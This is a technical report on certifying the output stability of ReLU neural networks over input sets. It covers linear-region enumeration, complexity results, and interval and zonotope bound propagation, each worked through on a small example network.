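# Certifying the output stability of neural networks over continuous sets of inputs

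## What it means to certify a network's output over a set of inputs

Neural network verification is the part of computer science that tries to prove statements about a trained network's outputs over whole regions of inputs. One such statement is that every image differing from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel receives the same label. Another is that every sensor reading in a given range leads to an estimate between 40 and 60 hours. Testing cannot prove such a statement, because a test set covers only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs in a region. A proof that covers the whole region is called a certificate.

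This report covers certificates of output stability, which prove that a network's outputs stay within a stated range, or within a stated distance of each other, for every input in a region. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) calls for a stability criterion to hold over a whole domain of inputs, "not just for a specific set of examples". *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, applied formal proofs and supporting statistics to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. The study identified scalability as the area where the tools need further work.

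### The network

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result:

z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), where z_0 is the input x.

In a ReLU network, σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is an ordinary function f that anyone who has the weights can write down in full. Verification analyzes this function and needs no data.

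The following network is small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

The network f has two inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons and one output that adds them up. Its true range on the square is [0, 2]. The output cannot fall below 0, because neither ReLU can, and f(−1, 0) = 0. If both ReLUs pass their inputs on, the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one does, the output is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. The output reaches 2 at (1, 0), for example, and since f is continuous, it takes every value between 0 and 2.

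We can't make this argument by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, because there are too many cases (the next section counts them). Later sections also apply their methods to this small network to see how closely they recover [0, 2]. How far a method's interval extends beyond [0, 2] gives a rough sense of how loose the method is.

### The input set

Certifying a network requires choosing a region of inputs. The most common choice is a box around a reference input x0, in which every coordinate may change by at most ε. This box is the ball of radius ε in the max norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. Other norms give balls of other shapes, such as the round Euclidean ball. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the max norm and the sum of absolute changes are popular because they lead to linear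 constraints.

Boxes treat the coordinates as independent, but real disturbances often change many coordinates together. When a lamp comes on, for example, all the pixels of a photograph brighten. A zonotope can describe this. It is defined by a centre c and generator vectors g1, …, gn, and it contains every point c + β1·g1 + … + βn·gn with each coefficient β between −1 and 1. (The square of the running example is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1).) For brightening, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, use one generator that adds ε to every pixel, plus a much smaller generator of length δ for each pixel.

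In an image of only two pixels, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, either pixel may change by up to 0.11, but the two changes never differ by more than 0.02. The smallest box around this zonotope has nearly six times its area, and it includes images in which one pixel brightens sharply while its neighbour darkens. A network could be perfectly stable under changes of lighting and still be unstable on these extra images, so a proof attempt on the box may fail even though the property holds on the zonotope.

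### The property

Write X for the input set and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Liu and colleagues use this form for the whole field, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), safety properties usually take the form of the same implication. It is also the basis of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues define a competition instance in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) as a network, an input condition, an output condition and a time limit. The reachable set is the set of all outputs f(x) with x in X, and the property holds exactly when this set lies inside Y.

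For a classifier, Y is easy to state. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the label, so a certificate only has to show that the same class keeps the highest score across the whole input set. For each rival class, Kopetzki and Günnemann compute the smallest value, over the reachable set, of that class's score minus the rival's. If all these values are positive, the label is fixed.

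Regression has no such natural threshold, and neither does a network that reconstructs images or computes a probability density. The outputs of these networks nearly always change slightly when the input changes, so someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. For regression, ISO/IEC ask whether it "remains stable on the domain", which leaves the user to choose the threshold. Kopetzki and Günnemann propose a specific threshold. For each output a, they define the extension l_a as the distance between its largest and smallest values in the reachable set. They define the extension l_in of an input feature in the same way on the input set; in a box with equal sides, it is the same for every feature. They count the network as stable if l_a ≤ l_in for every output. This comparison assumes that inputs and outputs share a scale, so both have to be standardised before training.

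On the square, the running example only just passes, because its output has width 2, the same as each input. Any method that overestimates the maximum output, even slightly, will fail to certify it.

Under this definition, a network can also pass the test on a set of inputs and fail it on a subset. The network passed on the square, but it fails on the smaller box inside it where x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 is between −0.1 and 0.1. Both ReLUs are on throughout this box, so f equals 2·x1 and the output runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The output width is therefore 0.4, while the input width is 0.2. Requiring the output to stay in a fixed range avoids this problem, because if f stays in [0, 2] on the square, it stays there on every subset.

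A further objection is that narrow outputs aren't necessarily good outputs. A network that returns the same number for every input has extension zero. When Kopetzki and Günnemann added a penalty for wide outputs to the training of regression models, the extensions shrank, but the test error rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on an abalone data set and from 0.12 to 0.18 on an airfoil data set. They consider the loss of accuracy insignificant, although the error on the airfoil data rose by half. The criterion therefore makes most sense where the right answer should stay the same across the input set, and ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for domains of that kind.

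Widths also treat each output separately. For a reconstructed image, a distance may be more natural, such as how far the whole reconstruction can move from the reconstruction of x0. For a density model, the quantity may be how far the density can drop from its value at x0. In both cases the reference output is a constant, and the problem keeps the form above. To bound the distance between the outputs of any two inputs in the set, a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. Ladner and colleagues point out that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the language the competition uses to state its problems, could not express this. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) formally defines the current version, which allows several applications of a network in one query.

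### Bounds from outside and from inside

Computing the reachable set exactly takes a lot of computation, so most methods compute an approximation instead. In a two-dimensional drawing of the output space, the acceptable region Y is one marked area, and the reachable set is another area with an irregular, unknown outline. An over-approximation contains the whole reachable set and usually some points outside it. An under-approximation lies entirely within the reachable set.

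An outer approximation is a set that contains every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs. If this set lies entirely inside the allowed region, so do all the outputs, and the property holds. If any actual output lies outside the region, the property fails, because some permitted input produces that output. If the approximation extends outside the region, that alone doesn't settle whether the property holds, because the part outside may contain no actual outputs.

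In the running example, the over-approximation [0, 2.5] proves that f never exceeds 3, but the looser over-approximation [0, 4] leaves this true claim undecided. The under-approximation [0.5, 1.8] refutes the claim that f never exceeds 1.5, and no over-approximation could refute it.

An undecided result can easily be misread as showing that a property holds or that it fails. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network whose output O should satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0 for all inputs in a unit square. A first over-approximation gave a lower bound of −2.1, below the required 0, and a possible counterexample. The network's actual output for that input satisfied the property, so the counterexample was spurious. However, after dividing the problem into smaller cases, the verifier found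 a different input that did violate the property.

A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A method that only computes over-approximations can be sound, but it is not complete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also applies these terms to the sets themselves, calling an exact reachable set sound and complete and an over-approximation sound but incomplete.

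The condition "given enough time" matters a good deal in practice, because a complete verifier that runs out of time has proved nothing. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, is complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But the competition limits each set of related instances to six hours in total, or 3.6 minutes per instance for a set of a hundred.

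Of the two, only soundness is essential to a certificate. The competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct verdict and deducting 150 for a wrong one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a method that is sound in theory can be unsound in its implementation, for example because of heuristics in the solvers that some methods rely on. A later section covers how often this happens.

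### Why testing can refute a certificate but never supply one

One bad input is enough to refute a claim about all inputs, and anyone can check it by running the network. When two tools disagree at VNN-COMP, the organisers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation and run its counterexample. Random sampling can find such an input, but an adversarial attack searches more purposefully, typically starting from a permitted input and following the network's gradient towards a worse output. Both methods produce only individual points of the reachable set, the set of all outputs the network can produce from the permitted inputs. These points form an under-approximation of that set, so they can show that some output violates the claim but not that every output satisfies it.

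In the running example, f equals 2, 2, 0 and 0 at the four corners of the square, and these values happen to be the exact ends of its range. The four values alone don't rule out a higher output inside the square, but f is convex, and a convex function on a square reaches its maximum at a corner. Trained networks are not convex in general, so evaluating them at the corners does not bound their outputs. Attacks can also miss the maximum. In a quarter of the square, both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.1) has no direction to follow and never finds an output above 0. A few restarts would fix this here, but with hundreds of inputs it is hard to know how many restarts are enough.

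Kopetzki and Günnemann measured how much sampling can underestimate the range of a network's outputs. They took an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, for 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, let each pixel vary by 0.001, and evaluated the network at a billion corners of the resulting box. The output pixel ranges they got were about half as wide as those of their under-approximation. An under-approximation can't be wider than the true range, so the true ranges were at least about twice as wide as the sampled ones. This is less surprising given that a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236.

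A billion samples may be enough if the claim is about probability, for example that at most one input in a million drawn from some distribution misbehaves. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method of this kind. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's developers report that the method scales better to large networks and input sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such guarantees depend on how the inputs are drawn, so they may not hold against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

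### The scope of a certificate

A certificate holds only for the specified input set and property. If the input set is a box around one test image, the proof gives no guarantee for images outside the box, which ISO/IEC list as a drawback of all such local properties. Global properties, which cover every valid input, are easiest to state where the inputs have a physical meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft. They are harder to state for photographs, because it is much harder to define which arrays of pixels count as valid.

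A stable output can also be wrong. If a network mistakes a lorry for a car in every image in the box, its label never changes, and a verifier can certify that. A certificate also covers only the inputs in the set. In the running example, the bound f ≤ 2 holds everywhere on the square, but the output is 3 at (1.5, 0), just outside it.

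## Linear regions: exact answers and why they are expensive

The hand calculation of the range [0, 2] for the running example went through cases, according to which of the two ReLUs passed its input on. The same division works for every ReLU network. Within each case the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and computers can quickly find the exact maximum of an affine function over a region with flat sides. A verifier that goes through all the cases is therefore sound and complete, but there can be far too many cases to go through.

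### One affine map for each activation pattern

An activation pattern records, for every ReLU in the network, whether it is on or off. A ReLU that is on returns its input unchanged, and one that is off returns zero, so a network with a fixed pattern has no nonlinearity left. To write this down, let D_i be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU of layer i that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. Layer i then computes

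z_i = D_i (W_i z_(i−1) + b_i).

Substituting each layer into the next gives z_i = A_i x + a_i, where

A_i = D_i W_i A_(i−1) and a_i = D_i (W_i a_(i−1) + b_i).

The recursion starts with A_0 equal to the identity matrix and a_0 equal to zero. The output layer has no ReLU, so its D is the identity.

The same quantities determine which inputs produce the pattern. The j-th ReLU of layer i receives w·(A_(i−1) x + a_(i−1)) + b, where w is row j of W_i and b is the j-th entry of b_i. This input is an affine function of x, and it must be at least zero if the ReLU is on and at most zero if it is off. Each ReLU therefore contributes one linear inequality, and the inputs x that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, the linear region of that pattern. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use this construction to check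 networks that are meant to prove that a control system never enters an unsafe state.

For many patterns, the inequalities contradict each other, so the region is empty. Where it isn't, some inequalities are usually redundant. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, remove these by solving a linear program for each inequality, which maximises its left-hand side subject to all the others. If the maximum is within the inequality's limit, they drop the inequality. The remaining inequalities correspond to the faces of the polytope.

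In the running example, the first ReLU receives x1 + x2 and the second receives x1 − x2. Each of these values changes sign across one diagonal of the square, and the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Part of the square | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right: −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
| on | off | top: −x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
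| off | on | bottom: x2 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2 | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] |
| off | off | left: x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | 0 only |

An affine function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so we only need to evaluate f at the origin and the four corners of the square. The union of the four triangles' ranges is [0, 2], the exact range of f on the square.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure. Suppose linear inequalities define both the input set X and the set of acceptable outputs Y. For each linear region and each inequality v·y ≤ u defining Y, one linear program maximises v·f(x) over the part of the region that lies in X. The property holds exactly when none of these maxima exceeds its limit u.

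### How many regions there are

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n conceivable patterns, but geometry rules out most of them when there are few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off at a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With d inputs, n hyperplanes create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through, and the number of regions it passes through equals the number of pieces into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it. Those pieces form an arrangement of the same kind with one dimension less, and repeating the argument gives the sum. For the running example the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

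With 50 ReLUs and 5 inputs, the limit is 2,369,936 regions, compared with about 10^15 patterns. But when a layer of n ReLUs has at least n inputs, the limit rises to 2^n, the total number of patterns. A network with 784 input pixels and a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can therefore have 2^100 regions, or about 10^30.

Depth raises the limit further. A ReLU in a later layer receives a piecewise linear function, so its boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier ReLU. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with two inputs, three ReLUs in the first layer and one in the second. The boundaries of the first three ReLUs are straight lines that create 7 regions. The boundary of the fourth is a closed ring that passes through 6 of these regions and splits each in two, which brings the total to 13, while four straight lines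 could create at most 11.

Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. The function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of T gives two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs in a single hidden layer produce at most 21 pieces on a line. In general, each layer can cut every existing region into as many pieces as the formula for one layer allows. Froese and colleagues therefore give an upper limit of order n^(hd) for h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each.

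Networks usually stay far below this limit. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that, for networks with random weights, the average number of regions grows at most like m^d/d!, where m is the total number of ReLUs. A single hidden layer of m ReLUs could reach roughly the same number, so on average depth adds few regions.

Yarbrough and colleagues also counted the regions of several networks exactly, each within a bounded set of inputs. The table compares their counts with the most regions that a single hidden layer with the same number of ReLUs could have.

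| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | One-layer maximum | Regions found | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 641 | 236 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 566,581 | 280,217 | 77.6 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 18,473 | 31,168 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 734 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

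ACAS Xu, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Each layer could multiply the number of regions by up to 2,369,936, which allows about 10^38 in total, but the network has fewer than 40,000. Depth adds more in the Stanford Bunny network, whose three layers of 16 ReLUs produce more regions than any single layer of 48 could. Network size is also a poor guide to the number of regions. Rejoin has four times as many ReLUs as LunarLander and the same number of inputs, but nearly 9,000 times as many regions.

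### Walking from region to region

Trying all 2^n patterns is infeasible even for the networks in the table, so the usual approach is to find one region and reach the others through shared faces. The algorithm in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) first runs the network on an input inside some region to get that region's activation pattern. It then removes the redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality belongs to a face, and flipping the corresponding ReLU gives the pattern of the region on the other side. The algorithm adds new patterns to a list and repeats the procedure for each one until the list is empty. It reaches every region because a chain of shared faces connects any two of them.

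In the running example, a walk from (0.5, 0.1) starts in the right-hand triangle. Flipping the second ReLU leads to the top triangle, and flipping the first leads to the bottom one. The left-hand triangle differs from the right-hand one in both ReLUs and touches it only at the origin, so the walk reaches it through the top or bottom triangle.

The time such a walk takes depends on the number of regions and how many neighbours each one has. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of neighbours is at most 2d for a network with d inputs, whatever its width and depth. The theorem excludes special weights, such as those that make too many boundaries meet at one point. In their small example with two inputs, 13 regions share 21 edges, so a region has about 3.2 neighbours on average, below the limit of 4. A larger network therefore has more regions, but they aren't more complicated on average.

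Hyperlyve, the tool that produced the counts in the table, speeds up the walk by working through the layers in order. The first layer cuts the input set into regions, the second layer cuts each of those into smaller ones, and so on. Regions cut from different parents never overlap, so processor cores can work on different parents independently. On a 64-core processor, Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million regions of Rejoin in under 16 minutes. RPM and a third tool, Relucent, did not finish within an hour.

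Yarbrough and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 150 times, which matches the result on ACAS Xu, where Relucent took 1,212 seconds and Hyperlyve took 8. RPM took 350 seconds on the same network and was slightly faster than Hyperlyve on L-Index and LunarLander. However, RPM returned wrong results on two other test networks, in which many boundaries meet at the origin.

Hyperlyve treats a candidate region as empty if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius below a small tolerance. Its completeness proof doesn't cover this cut-off, so in principle the tool could skip a very thin region and give an inexact answer.

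Many questions don't require the whole list of regions; a certificate, for example, only needs those that meet its input set. Ren and colleagues visit only the regions along the surface where the network's output is zero, because the safety condition they check depends only on those regions. Woods and colleagues start at a single input and search outwards until they find a region where the network makes a different decision. In the worst case this search goes through every pattern, but they expect it to stop early in practice.

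### Cutting a line segment exactly

Enumeration takes much less computation if the input set is a line segment. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) describes ExactLine, a method for this case that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019. Along a segment, the input to each first-layer ReLU is an affine function of position, so it crosses zero at most once. ExactLine cuts the segment at these crossings. The layer is affine on each piece and maps it to another straight segment, so the method only needs to compute where the endpoints go. It then repeats this process at the next layer on the resulting chain of segments.

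On the segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) in the running example, the first ReLU switches on at x1 = −0.5 and the second at x1 = 0.5. The outputs at x1 = −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and f is linear between neighboring points. These four evaluations therefore give the output at every point of the segment, whereas four random samples would give it only at the sampled points.

Each layer of n ReLUs cuts every piece into at most n + 1 smaller ones, so h hidden layers produce at most (n + 1)^h pieces. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs. It also implies that a straight path between any two regions crosses fewer than (n + 1)^h boundaries, which agrees with the limit Gaines and Bi prove for the number of steps between regions.

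The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with depth. According to Mirman and colleagues, this is a significant concern for networks that generate images, where better models produce more pieces, but not for classifiers. A later section covers this problem.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, apply the same idea to VGG and ResNet image classifiers, which are far too large for a full list of regions. They start at an input x and move in a direction v. While the activation pattern stays the same, a ReLU that receives the value p at x receives p + λq after a step of length λ, where q is that value's rate of change along v. The ReLU switches at λ = −p/q, and the smallest positive λ over all ReLUs gives the next boundary. They then repeat the calculation from that boundary.

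They force every step to be longer than 10^−6 to make sure it crosses the boundary. About 2% of the regions they found were no longer than this, so the procedure may have skipped others. This hardly affects their study, which compares the numbers of regions in different networks, but a certificate would also need an argument that covers any skipped regions.

### Why no method is fast on every network

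Enumeration takes a long time when there are many regions. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method, even one that avoids listing the regions, is fast on every network.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether some input in a box violates a given property is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. Here the proof is the activation pattern of a violating input, from which a single linear program recovers such an input. NP-completeness means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe that none exists. Sälzer and Lange later showed that the problem is NP-complete even with a single hidden layer.

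A short construction shows why. It starts from the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem about variables that can be true or false. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three different variables, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The construction turns the formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The output F is a sum of penalties:

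- Each clause adds ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three terms and "not c" counts as 1 − c. The clause above adds ReLU(c − a − b). At inputs of 0 and 1, the penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- Each variable x adds x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. This penalises values in between.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, F is 0 at that assignment. If none does, F is at least 1 everywhere in the box. In that case, rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false, so all three of that clause's terms are 0 there. Let e1, e2 and e3 be the amounts by which rounding changed the clause's three variables. At the original input the three terms equal e1, e2 and e3, so the clause adds at least 1 − (e1 + e2 + e3) to F. The three variables add e1 + e2 + e3, so F is at least 1.

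The property "F is at least 1/2 on the whole box" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so a verifier that could always decide such properties quickly could also decide satisfiability quickly.

Froese and colleagues state that approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard. The function 1 − F has a maximum of exactly 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it isn't, so even a very rough estimate of the maximum would determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

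Adding one more hidden layer gives the network ReLU(1 − F). Its output is 0 on the whole box if the formula has no satisfying assignment, and reaches 1 somewhere in the box otherwise. Deciding whether the output changes at all over the input set is therefore already NP-hard with two hidden layers. The same argument applies to the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, because it is zero for a constant function. Froese and colleagues show that computing it exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two.

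A true property may have no short proof, even though one bad input is enough to refute a false one. If every true property had a short proof, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, and most researchers believe they are different.

### Networks with few inputs

The construction above needs one input for every variable of the formula, but many networks in control systems have only a handful of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that a verifier can enumerate the regions and solve the linear programs in time n^(hd), times a factor polynomial in the size of the problem, where d is the number of inputs and h is the number of hidden layers. When d and h are fixed, this is polynomial time.

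However, the exponent grows with the number of inputs d. With one hidden layer, doubling the width n multiplies n^(hd) by 4 for two inputs and by 1,024 for ten. A running time such as 2^d·n^3 would be far better, because d would affect only the factor multiplying n^3. Problems that can be solved in this kind of running time are called fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese and colleagues show that verification is almost certainly not one of them, even with a single hidden layer. They start from a graph whose nodes have k different colours and ask whether it contains one node of each colour such that all k are joined to each other. This is the multicoloured clique problem, which researchers believe is not fixed-parameter tractable in k. The reduction turns it into a network with only k inputs, one for each colour, in three steps:

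1. Every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property.
2. For each colour, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 wherever that colour's input equals the number of one of its nodes.
3. For each edge, it adds a ridge of height 1 wherever the inputs for the two colours add up to the sum of the edge's two node numbers.

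Suppose the red nodes have numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins red 2 to blue 4. At the input (2, 4), the output is 3 because both spikes and the ridge contribute. At (1, 4), the inputs sum to 5, which matches no edge, so the output is 2. With k colours, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains the required clique. Otherwise, its maximum is at least 1 lower. The spikes and ridges are narrow enough that an input between the whole numbers can't trigger a ridge without a matching edge.

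This result also limits how much any algorithm can improve on enumeration. It relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that satisfiability with three terms per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues therefore call plain enumeration "essentially optimal" for a fixed number of layers.

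Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input variable, if the number of layers can grow. This is possible because adding layers can greatly increase the number of linear pieces even on a line, as when each extra copy of the function T doubled it.

The same paper derives a consequence for zonotopes, which the next section uses to store reachable sets. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the weights can be scaled so that each ReLU has output weight +1 or −1. The input weight vectors of the ReLUs with output weight +1 generate one zonotope, and those of the ReLUs with output weight −1 generate another. The output is positive for some input exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second.

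For example, to check whether the running example f ever exceeds 2·ReLU(x1), we compare their zonotopes. The zonotope for f is the diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the one for 2·ReLU(x1) is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The diamond doesn't fit inside the segment, so f must exceed 2·ReLU(x1) somewhere, such as at (0, 1), where f is 1 and 2·ReLU(x1) is 0. Checking whether one zonotope contains another is therefore as hard as verifying these networks.

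### What the theorems mean for trained networks

Unless P = NP, every sound verifier that always runs in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some true properties, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee bounds within a fixed factor of the true maximum.

But these theorems are about the hardest networks, and their proofs use weights chosen to encode a formula or a graph. Training doesn't select weights for that purpose. The LunarLander network, for example, has 128 ReLUs and 8 inputs but only 734 regions in its input domain, which a computer can check in seconds.

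The number of cases to check depends on the input set as well as the network. If all but u of the ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the input set, at most 2^u patterns can occur there, however large the network is. In the smaller box from the previous section, for example, both ReLUs of the running example are always on, so a verifier that establishes this has only one case to check. Small input sets are therefore often much easier to handle than the worst case suggests, and the sections on bounding and splitting rely heavily on this.

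Even without considering the theorems, full enumeration is unlikely to be feasible for networks that take images as input. The networks in the table have at most 8 inputs, while an image has hundreds or thousands. Gamba and colleagues study lines because they think a full count requires too much computation for large networks with many inputs.

Their results also suggest that a full list of regions would contain much repetition. They trained ResNet18 classifiers of increasing width and followed paths between training images. The number of regions along these paths kept rising with width, but once the networks were large enough to fit their training data, further increases in width brought their outputs closer to a straight line along the paths. Many neighbouring regions in the wide networks must therefore have had nearly the same affine map. Enumeration solves a separate problem for each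 of these regions, even though a single, slightly loose bound could cover them all.

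## Pushing a set of inputs through the network layer by layer

Set propagation avoids listing linear regions by carrying a simply shaped set through the network, layer by layer. Starting from the input set, it computes for each layer a set that contains everything the layer can output. Since no step leaves out a reachable point, the last set contains the whole reachable set. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, trace the approach to abstract interpretation, a framework that computer scientists first used to prove properties of ordinary programs.

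Each layer applies an affine step and then a ReLU step. Which step adds error depends on the shape used to represent the set. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so only the ReLU step adds error. If the set is a box, the error comes from the affine step, because the output is generally not a box and has to be enclosed in a larger one, while the ReLU step is exact.

### Intervals

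The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes w·z + b, where each entry z_j lies between l_j and u_j. To get the lower bound, interval arithmetic uses l_j wherever the weight w_j is positive and u_j wherever it is negative. The upper bound uses the opposite choices. ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Pushing a box through the whole network takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

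In the running example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU has the range [0, 2]. Adding these two intervals gives [0, 4], which is twice as wide as the true output range, [0, 2].

The error comes from the final addition, not the ReLU step, since each ReLU does take every value from 0 to 2. An output of 4 would require both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to equal 2, but the first happens only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). The two intervals don't record that the neurons share inputs, so interval arithmetic adds values that never occur together. In a shorter example from Lemesle and colleagues, x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic places x − x in [−2, 2].

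This happens even where the network is affine. In the smaller box from the first section, with x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, both ReLUs are always on and each has the range [0.3, 0.7]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.6, 1.4] for the output, while the true range is [0.8, 1.2]. In a deep network, the bounds can loosen in this way at every layer.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope expresses every neuron in terms of the same coefficients β1, …, βm, each between −1 and 1. For the running example, set x1 = β1 and x2 = β2. The two hidden neurons then receive β1 + β2 and β1 − β2, and the shared coefficients preserve the dependence between them. An affine layer with weights W and biases b maps the centre c to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg. A neuron's range is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries.

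If this range is entirely positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, the output is zero. A neuron whose range [l, u] contains both positive and negative values is unstable. Its output has a bend at zero, which a zonotope can't represent exactly. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the ReLU graph between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is λ = u/(u − l). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Everything between them has the form

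y = λz + μ + μ·β_new, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here z is the neuron's input, and β_new is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. Other slopes would also be sound, but Singh and colleagues prove that this one gives the parallelogram with the smallest area.

In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ and μ are both 1/2:

y1 = ½(β1 + β2) + ½ + ½β3

y2 = ½(β1 − β2) + ½ + ½β4

Their sum is 1 + β1 + ½β3 + ½β4, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3 because β2 cancels. The lower bound is worse because the lower line goes below zero, which a ReLU's output can't do.

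The zonotope interval, [−1, 3], is therefore no narrower than [0, 4]. Minimising the area for each neuron separately doesn't always minimise the width of the output. Using any slope λ from 0 to 1/2 for both neurons gives the output interval [−2λ, 4 − 2λ], whose width is always 4. Both [0, 4] and [−1, 3] contain the reachable set, so their intersection [0, 3] does too. PyRAT runs intervals alongside its other shapes by default and intersects the results. On the smaller box, where no neuron is unstable, the zonotope gives exactly [0.8, 1.2].

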